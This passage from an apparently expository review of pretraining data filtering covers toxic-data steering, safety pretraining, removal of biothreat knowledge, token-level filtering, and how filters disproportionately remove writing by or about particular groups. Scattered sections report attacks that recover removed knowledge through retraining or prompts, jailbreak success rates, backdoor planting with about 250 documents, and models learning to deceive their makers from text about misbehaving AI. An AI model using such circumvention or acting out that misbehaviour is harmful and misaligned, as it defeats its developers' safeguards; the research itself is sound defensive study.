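The practical result also has limits. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, whose average penalty for predicting ordinary text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, against a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering did almost no damage to the 4chan model, which was still less toxic than the strongly steered clean model on ToxiGen but more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scored 20.1 to the clean model's 13.3. Steering also helped against automated attacks designed to extract harmful answers. Without steering, these attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one.

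The smallest share of 4chan data in the experiment was 5%, far more than the 0.2% of documents that Meta classified as probably toxic in its Llama 2 corpus. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a developer should leave in the abuse found in an ordinary crawl. 4chan posts are also conversational, unlike most of C4, and the main experiment had no comparison model trained on polite forum posts. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can use the more toxic model without the steering.

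### Rewriting instead of deleting

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with deletion and tried several alternatives. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages and other text that they had scored from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

Right after safety training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The team then trained them further on mathematics problems, because even such harmless training tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on documents scoring 0 complied with 43.8%. Removing everything doubtful had therefore made the model less safe.

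Adding text worked better. The compliance rate fell to 33.6% when the training data included rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3, with explanations of what was sensitive about them. Adding dialogues based on the worst documents, in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, lowered the rate to 25.1%. Adding essays on the ethics of the same material lowered it to 20.0%.

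The team also scattered a warning tag through harmful documents during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harmful text. Software could then discard continuations likely to lead the model to produce the tag. The compliance rate fell to about 8%. Adding tags only in post-training left it at about 30%, which suggests that a model learns to distinguish harmful text more durably in pretraining.

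General test results stayed close to those of a model trained on ordinary web text. The paper is inconsistent about one possible drawback, more refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but a test with 300 such requests showed none.

Rewriting can lose information that these tests don't measure. One published example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and were often connected to racism. The published excerpt of the dialogue leaves out the town, the year and that Americans bought such postcards as popular souvenirs. A reader learns more about the society that made the postcard from that last detail than from the parent's explanation.

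### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removing knowledge is a different problem from removing abuse. Anthropic points out that refusal training and filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", so an attacker who gets past these safeguards can still reach that knowledge. An attacker can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build models that had never learned about biological threats. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers, then removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a final training stage of 50 billion tokens, one version of the model used the same rule, while another used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restore those that looked harmless. Every model trained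 on a total of 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little text to replace the removed documents.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could score 46% just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others.

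| Test | Unfiltered | Word list throughout | Word list, with a classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (chance is 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Answers judged separately (chance is 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens from the kind of papers they had tried to exclude. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only in post-training had in earlier work. Benign further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, but it didn't bring back the knowledge that filtering had removed.

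The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the need for computing power wouldn't stop a determined group. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding the right text would be harder, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Their argument seems plausible for secret or scattered knowledge, but less so for anything a library already holds in one place.

Filtering fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. When the researchers asked filtered models about a paper and supplied its summary, the models answered well. A chatbot that can search the web could find such papers itself. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone with a search tool could look up the papers without the model's help. This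 is a fair point about isolated facts, but a model might still help a novice understand or combine them.

The general test scores also don't show some of what is lost. The word list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", and in one labelled set, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the knowledge the team was targeting. A model could become much less useful to a student of vaccines with little change in its average score across many subjects.

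Anthropic tried something similar with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, described only as medium-sized, on equal numbers of documents, with and without a filter. Filtering reduced the model's score on questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which the company calls a 33% reduction. The model didn't get significantly worse at prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, but its results in mathematics were erratic. Stricter filters mainly worsened its performance in chemistry and biology.

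The model trained without a filter knew little about weapons, so this is weak evidence about a model that knows a lot. The experiment may be more useful as a guide to choosing a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, sorted test documents better than the other classifiers did. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on flagged pages, the model trained on the remaining pages knew slightly more about weapons than the one trained without a filter. A possible reason is that the test documents were written by AI and real web pages may have been too different from them.

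### Filtering words instead of documents

Filters that remove whole documents discard harmless text when only one passage is a problem. A footballer's biography may contain a paragraph about knee surgery, and a filter aimed at medicine has to either keep that paragraph or discard the whole biography. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

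They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect of filtering as the amount of computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. An unfiltered model could match the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens using less than 1/7,000 of the computing, and the largest model trained with document filtering using about 1/30. After token filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as unfiltered models. They did no worse on questions about other subjects, including biology.

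This is an impressive demonstration, but few people would want the resulting chatbot, which would be useless to someone asking about a child's fever. Medicine was only a stand-in, but filtering virology would raise the same difficulty. Vaccine researchers and would-be attackers need much of the same knowledge, and even a better filter can't remove a text for one group and keep it for the other.

### Why abuse and biology behave differently

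The results on 4chan agree with the earlier work more than the title *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* suggests. Both Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that more toxic training text made uncorrected models more toxic and better at recognising toxicity. These findings appear to conflict with the experiments on weapons and medicine, where removing text clearly worked.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the content explains the difference. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on exact information. To check this, they attacked two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and was much easier to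 mislead with a prompt that gave examples of compliance with harmful requests.

The safety gained from filtering also depends on how easily an attacker can put back what was removed. An attacker can demonstrate an insulting tone in a few lines of prompt, and the model already knows words such as "vermin" and "filthy" from pest-control advice and cleaning tips. To restore a working knowledge of virology, the attacker would need to supply many papers, or a search tool that finds the right one.

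Removing medical text and removing harmful text had opposite effects on refusals. Rathi and Radford report that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, while Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmless text was worse at refusing harmful requests. Perhaps a model needs to see very little medical text to recognize a medical question. But telling a threat from a joke, or a slur from a historian's quotation of it, takes experience of both.

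This explanation fits the results, but it needs a better test because the experiments differed in model size, filter strictness and type of attack. None of these studies removed abusive text and biology text separately from the same corpus and then attacked the resulting models in the same ways.

### Opinions and expectations

None of these experiments tried to remove an opinion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) came closest, testing whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive their makers or turn on them. A model might learn from these that AI systems behave that way, then do the same.

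*Alignment Pretraining* reports on models of 6.9 billion parameters trained with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. More text about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse in tests. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score, a measure of bad conduct, from 45% to 9%. The effect was weaker after post-training but didn't disappear, and general ability barely changed. The paper also notes that the method doesn't obviously require developers to filter anything out. The result suggests that developers can change a model's expectations by altering the balance of text on a subject, without deleting one side, although a good score in tests doesn't guarantee good conduct in use.

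The Llama 2 experiment on Chinese state media suggests the same about political opinions. A few thousand scripted articles shifted the model's answers, but deleting such articles might have less effect than adding them did, because ordinary Chinese web pages pushed the answers in the same direction. An opinion can remain in a corpus through what people take for granted, even if no one states it.

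A racist pamphlet of the kind a library might scan contains slurs, an argument, and facts about the movement behind it. Post-training can stop a model from using the slurs in ordinary conversation, probably more easily if the model has learned to recognise them. Historians' replies in the corpus can counter the argument. Deleting the pamphlet would do little to keep the model from learning facts such as what the movement claimed and which laws it wanted, unless the developer also removed most of the histories that describe the movement.

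### How far the results carry over to the largest models

Commercial chatbots learn from far more text than any model in these experiments did. Even Olmo 3, an open model that is not among the largest, was pretrained on more than ten times as much text as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

The most encouraging evidence on filtering out knowledge comes from Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, whether they removed tokens or whole documents. They also found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer sets a stricter cut-off and trains a large enough model. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue. More capable models may learn from fewer examples, so each missed document would matter more. In tests, the word list in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2% of the documents it was meant to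 catch, or 2,000 in every 100,000. That may be too many, since Souly's team planted a trigger phrase with about 250 documents, although virology is much harder to learn than a trigger phrase.

A very capable model might work out some of the knowledge filtered out of its training data from ordinary textbooks, but small models aren't capable enough to test this. A model with web search could also look up some of what was removed, which further weakens the case for filtering. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find and hard to work out from other material.

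The findings on toxic text are even less certain to carry over. In the version of Olmo-1B with 10% 4chan, the forum supplied about 2.2 billion tokens. If 0.2% of Olmo 3's pretraining text were toxic, that would be almost 12 billion tokens. A large corpus might therefore contain enough abuse for a model to learn to recognise it, even if the share is tiny. But the effect may depend on the share rather than the amount, and the experiment varied both together. Larger models also have more dimensions in which to represent concepts separately, so entanglement may be less of a problem for them.

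Companies that train the largest models could settle some of this, but they publish few details of their filtering. Even Anthropic's account of its weapons filter, which gives test results, leaves out the share of documents removed.

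## Whose writing do the filters remove?

Some groups lose more harmless text to filters than others do. The lost text may be written by members of the group or by other people about them. Suppose a lesbian author keeps a gardening blog, and a newspaper reports on a lesbian wedding. The newspaper's journalist may well not be a lesbian. A blocklist containing the word "lesbian" would delete the report and keep the blog. A quality filter that gives chatty prose a low score might do the opposite.

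Authorship is hard to study because most web pages don't identify their authors. Researchers have used substitutes such as a school's address, a website owner's description of themselves, or dialect. Mentions of a group are easier to count, since a program can search for names and identity words, but a high removal rate for mentions doesn't show that filters remove the group's own writing.

### School newspapers

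*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* used a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. For 968 of the schools, the researchers compared each newspaper's average score with statistics about the school and census figures for its area.

Larger schools and schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas had higher scores. Each effect was small once the researchers had allowed for the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, a school scored one point higher if local home values were twice as high, or if the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. But the effects add up, and by these figures a school in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 12 points more than a school of the same size in a wholly rural county, where 20% have degrees and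 a typical home costs $100,000. Under the formula OpenAI used for GPT-3, a page scoring 42 was nearly twice as likely to get into the corpus as a page scoring 30, although both chances were below 2%.

All these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Student opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

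High scores also had little to do with other measures of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Among essays from an English-language exam, scores were tied far more closely to the question than to the examiner's grade, and essays about advertising scored highest. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

These results concern a filter from 2020 and may not hold for newer ones that use other reference texts. Reference texts can even change how a filter scores irrelevant features such as length. The copy of GPT-3's filter gave student opinion pieces about 9 extra points for each doubling in length, whereas *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that gave shorter texts higher scores because its reference texts happened to be short.

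### What website owners write about themselves

Many websites have an "About" page where the owner mentions their job, location or interests. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used these pages to describe the owners of 10.3 million English-language websites. They then tested ten filters, one at a time, on one other page from each site.

DeepMind's Gopher rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of pages from legal sites. The fashion pages often consisted of product names and specifications and probably relied on pictures that a text corpus can't include.

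Filters that compare pages with reference texts behaved much like topic filters. The team set each one to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter trained on Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma". A copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. When the team set the same filter to keep the top 10%, it kept 37% of the pages by game developers. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs tended to score slightly lower.

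Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Pages by organisations were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to lose a smaller share of their pages than individuals, because organisations can pay for editing.

### The C4 blocklist and African American English

A blocklist can remove writing both by and about a group. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared Google's C4 corpus with a version made without C4's blocklist, using a classifier to estimate which variety of American English each document most resembled. The blocklist came from a search engine, which had used it to keep offensive words out of its suggestions.

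| Variety of English | Documents the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The blocklist was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Only about 31% of a sample of removed documents were in largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers read 50 removed documents containing the words "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most were the kind of material the list was meant to remove. Without the blocklist, C4 would have contained more ordinary writing about gay people, but also more pornography that uses the same words.

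The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the classifier was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check samples of what the same classifier found in C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Of the texts in the final C4 that did have features of the dialect, the speakers thought 51% were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those looked machine-generated, and some were companies' social media posts imitating slang. The 42% that the blocklist removed therefore probably included some spam and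 some song lyrics.

The dialect is rare in every corpus that Deas and colleagues examined. It appears in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in general-purpose corpora, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the educational version of FineWeb. That is about a thirtieth of its share in the full FineWeb corpus. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, and *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model, lists it among the training data.

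The same team tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to the English associated with white Americans. Most of the filters gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday conversation in the dialect than to tweets or hip hop lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so even a fairer filter would have little natural speech to keep.

### Images

The CLIP filter that LAION used also affects some groups more than others. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the filter's effect on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a research project on building image datasets. They kept the best-matching 30% of pairs, as DataComp had done.

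Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words. OpenAI didn't design CLIP to detect harmful text, so a filter can produce this pattern without a list of forbidden words.

The results for women depended on whether the researchers counted faces or captions. They used Amazon's face-recognition software to label about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Yet captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. Pictures of older women passed less often than pictures of men of the same age, but among children and teenagers, girls passed more often than boys.

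Hong and colleagues also estimated race by comparing faces with a reference set. Faces labelled Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those labelled white, Latino and Black. Going by these labels, which are a program's guesses, the filter didn't remove every minority at a higher rate than white people.

The effect on language was larger. English captions made up 35.5% of the original sample, and 48% of them passed, which would raise their share to about 57%. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so CLIP is probably worse at matching a picture with a Thai caption, even an accurate one.

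### Why one filter removes more women and another more men

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in samples from Common Crawl and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that three filters removed.

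| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The blocklist removes more mentions of women because it mostly matches sexual words, which often occur near the names of women who work in pornography. When the researchers looked up the people in sentences that the harm filters had flagged, the most common occupation among Western women was "pornographic actor", which wasn't in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" was similarly overrepresented. The most frequent match was "dick", so some of the removed mentions of men may have been of people with that name.

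The quality filters instead remove pages that differ from their reference texts, and those pages name more men. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain why. The pages' topics may be part of the reason, at least for the filter trained on Wikipedia, because actors and singers are common among the women in the samples, and Lucy's team found that a similar filter gave high scores to pages about film and music. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it fits the OpenWebText filter less well.

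The percentages can be misleading about the final corpus. Before filtering, women made up 21.5% of the mentions. At the removal rates in the table, the blocklist would lower that share to 21.2% and the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%, even though the OpenWebText filter deletes about eight times as many mentions of Western women. Both changes are much smaller than the original imbalance, which exists partly because people write more about men on the web and partly because Wikidata lists more men than women.

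### A newer audit and its weak points

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block what they classify as unsafe. The comparison used sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a place of origin. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention transgender or cisgender people.

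| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list of slurs (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT classifier (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but for transgender people this is true only of the three guardrails and one filter, the blocklist. The blocklist also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women, compared with 47.3% of sentences about men.

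The team calculated these rates only from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all transgender mentions a filter would remove. The rates can also differ between two groups when a filter removes the same share of sentences about each. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about Welsh people and 1,000 about Scots, and the blocklist flags 30 of each. If other filters flag 10 more sentences about the Welsh and 30 more about the Scots, the blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is 75% for the Welsh and 50% for the Scots, even though it removed 3% of the sentences about each group. The published figures also don't quite match the team's description. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%.

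The gap may still be real, since the guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often and agreed with the blocklist more than with any other filter. But much of the web text that contains transgender terms may be pornography, as were many of the removed pages containing "gay" and "lesbian". The audit doesn't report separate results for pornographic and other pages.

Some regional figures look stranger. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1%. Results this uniform are unlikely to come from varied writing about Guatemala and Costa Rica. They could come from a single sexual advert copied onto many pages, and the team doesn't mention removing duplicates when it describes its data.

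Two linguistics undergraduates on an internship judged 500 sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the percentages don't estimate how often a filter is wrong in ordinary use. The students also considered what harm removing a sentence might do, which led to some generous decisions. For example, they recommended keeping an advert for "call girls in Hyderabad" because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, though a developer could reasonably delete it as spam. Other examples are more persuasive, such as a description of how a wart is examined, which Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic.

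### Languages with little web text

Filters for English can remove pages written in English. When Lucy and colleagues tested one common language-detection program, it was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Sometimes the program misread the names of people, places and products as foreign text. Other pages did use more than one language, for example giving the same information in Chinese and English. Pages linked to Asia scored lower even after the team allowed for topic and length. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

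Smaller languages also have few collections of good examples for training a quality filter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* tries to solve this by using English filters. The researchers had a language model translate about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and another English one, and trained a small program to predict those scores from the original text. The program can score new pages without translating them.

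The researchers trained models on the top 10% of pages in each language. These models did about as well as models trained on text from earlier multilingual filters, including on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. With a separate cut-off for each language, a Swahili page is ranked only against other Swahili pages.

The evidence is weaker for languages outside the 20 with the most text after English, because the researchers had too few tests to compare trained models. Instead, they checked that the program scored encyclopaedia-style text higher than ordinary web pages, or that its scores agreed with those of large language models given similar instructions. Both checks show that an English standard can carry over to another language, but not that it suits what people write in that language. Much of the online text in a small language may be folk tales, radio transcripts and religious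 texts, which the English standard could rank below a translated encyclopaedia entry.

### Do the removals lead to worse service?

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared models trained on C4 with and without the documents that a classifier scored as toxic. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well. The filtered model predicted both less well, and the drop was larger for actresses. Filtering also worsened predictions of text about minority ethnic groups more than predictions of text about European Americans. Predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, so the filter created a new disadvantage.

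The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Before filtering, the average penalty per token was 5.53 for tweets in African American English and 4.77 for the others, which means that the model gave the correct next token about half as much probability in the African American English tweets.

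The strictest filter in that experiment made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size, so most developers would probably choose a milder cut-off. Predicting text poorly also doesn't necessarily mean serving people poorly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* warns that a model that predicts text well on average may still write badly about a particular group.

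*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in versions of GPT-2 made less toxic after pretraining. These models wrote less relevant continuations of tweets in African American English than of the same tweets rewritten in white-aligned English. The experiment didn't test a pretraining filter, but the paper's explanation applies to any toxicity classifier. People who label training examples often don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a word such as "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity.

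Finished chatbots serve some English speakers worse than others. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a study in which native speakers rated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to messages in several varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Jamaican. Replies to the less privileged varieties contained more stereotypes and condescension. Filtering may have contributed, but so may a shortage of web text in these varieties, prejudice in what people write about their speakers, or post-training. To separate the effect of filtering from the others, researchers would have to ask speakers of each dialect to rate chatbots that differ only in filtering.

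### Attempted remedies

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends that developers stop using blocklists on web text. A less drastic option is to score documents and let whoever trains a model decide which to delete. RedPajama-v2, an open corpus, works this way and had the highest share of African American English in the study by Deas and colleagues. But anyone who applies the usual filters to it will probably lose much of that text.

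Developers can also test a filter on different groups' writing before using it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that very few developers had tried to limit the damage to minorities. The main exception they found was the team that built the first Dolma corpus, which checked its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Better labels would also help, but Xu and colleagues note that such labels cost more to collect and that methods for correcting biased labels afterwards were still far from perfect.

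Adding more text from an underrepresented group isn't always an improvement. Deas and colleagues had native speakers read samples from C4, and the speakers judged that about a quarter of the texts in their dialect reinforced stereotypes, although they often disagreed about which ones. Collecting natural conversations would represent the dialect more accurately, but it would raise questions of privacy and consent, and some people would rather not have their writing in a corpus. Not everyone who speaks a dialect wants a chatbot to imitate it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model would still need to learn from the dialect to understand what those users write.

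## What would it mean for training data to represent a society's values?

Filters remove some groups' writing at higher rates than others', but whether the remaining corpus is unrepresentative depends on what it is meant to represent. What people have written differs from what they believe, and some of what they believe is false or cruel. People who discuss training data use at least five standards for what it should represent, often without saying which. Immigration is useful for comparing these standards because researchers have counted documents on each side and Gallup has polled Americans about it since 1965.

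### Five standards, tested on immigration

A corpus could mirror what people have written. Common Crawl aims for something like this by trying to be representative of the open web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large samples from several open corpora of this kind to find out which opinions they contain. A language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing eight kinds of policy, including restrictive migration policy (limits on immigration, border control and deportation). The table compares the counts with polling from Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*. For the polls, "for" means wanting less immigration and "against" means wanting more.

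| | For restriction | Against | For, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (pretraining) | 413 documents | 588 documents | 41% |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 234 | 280 | 46% |
| The Pile (pretraining) | 459 | 533 | 46% |
| Olmo's example answers (post-training) | 17 | 87 | 16% |
| Olmo's pairs of answers (post-training) | 76 | 160 | 32% |
| US adults, June 2024 | 55% | 16% | 77% |
| US adults, June 2026 | 29% | 31% | 48% |

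The comparison is rough. Someone can write in favour of border control without wanting fewer immigrants, the documents come from English-language writers in any country, and the last column leaves out the 35% of Americans who in 2026 wanted to keep immigration at its present level. Still, a corpus that mirrored the web would lean somewhat against restriction, because of who writes about immigration and how often.

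To match the population's views instead, developers would weight each document by the share of people who agree with it. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defend matching for some uses, such as simulating a survey before running it, but are more doubtful about general chatbots because it isn't clear whose views ChatGPT should match. Public opinion also changes faster than a corpus can. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans wanting less immigration fell from 55% in June 2024 to 30% a year later, while Dolma 3 contains web pages from as far back as 2013. A corpus weighted to match the 2024 poll would have been badly out of date by the time anyone used the model.

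A model can also match a national average and still be seriously wrong about the groups within the country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right. In Gallup's poll, 47% of Democrats wanted more immigration and 48% of Republicans wanted less, so a model could match the country fairly well while misrepresenting both parties.

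A less demanding standard is to include enough material on every reasonable view for a model to explain it well. On immigration, the corpus would need good arguments about wages, housing and public services, written by people who believe them. Whether documents favouring restriction make up 30% or 45% of the total would matter much less. Pretraining corpora probably already meet this standard for the main positions on immigration, though counting documents can't confirm it. They may not meet it for the views of people who publish little, such as recent migrants or residents of a small border town. This seems the most practical standard for a corpus because it doesn't need revising after every poll.

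Deciding which answers count as reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A popular falsehood could pass the second test. They warn of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has.

Other people would begin by excluding whatever violates basic rights. Ceron and colleagues point out that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism. On immigration, this standard would remove calls to attack migrants, and probably the racist pamphlet, but would keep the case for admitting fewer people. A proposal to bar immigrants of one religion is a harder case, because some voters regard it as an attack on religious freedom and others as a security measure. Removing abusive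 text also makes a model worse at recognising abuse.

The remaining standard is expert or editorial judgement of accuracy. Developers who give extra weight to Wikipedia already rely on a version of it. It works best on questions of fact, such as how legal immigration affects job opportunities for workers born in the US. Gallup found that 33% of Americans think it reduces them, while 27% think it improves them. A corpus should reflect what economists have found about this, regardless of the poll results. But economists can't determine how many immigrants a country ought to admit, and an editor who strongly favours one answer may start to see arguments for other answers as errors.

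A developer can combine several of these standards, for example by using expert judgement for factual claims, excluding incitement to violence, and checking that the corpus explains the remaining positions well.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerable model can answer faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. The table applies these ideas to the question "Should the United States admit fewer immigrants?"

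| Kind | What the model does | What it needs from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case for fewer, for more and for the present level | A good explanation of each position |
| Steerable | Answers as, say, a Catholic farmer in Texas might, if asked to | Enough text by such people to learn how they reason |
| Distributional | Says "fewer" in about 29% of its answers | Text in roughly the right proportions |

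Pretraining data alone can't produce an Overton-pluralistic chatbot, one that presents several sides of an issue. Given an angry opening paragraph, a base model will probably write more of the same argument. Post-training can teach a model to present other sides too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this, where an earlier system had combined several models. But a model can only explain arguments that it has learned or that are in the prompt.

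Steerability similarly depends on the training data. If the corpus contains many articles about evangelical Christians but few by them, a model asked to take an evangelical's perspective may produce an outsider's stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani note that a change in a model's answer doesn't prove that the new answer is faithful to the people it is meant to represent.

The proportions of the corpus matter most for distributional pluralism. Pretraining penalizes a model least when its probabilities match the frequencies in its data. If the corpus contained many answers to a question from random members of a population, the model would therefore learn to give each answer about as often as they did. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more data from the target population. But real corpora are seldom like a random survey, because a few people may write most of the documents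 on a subject.

### Raising a view from 5% of documents to 30%

Suppose that 30% of people hold a view, but it appears in only 5% of the documents about the subject. Developers who want to match the population must make each of those documents count for more. If all the documents are equally long and each one expressing the view gets weight *w*, while the others keep a weight of 1, then

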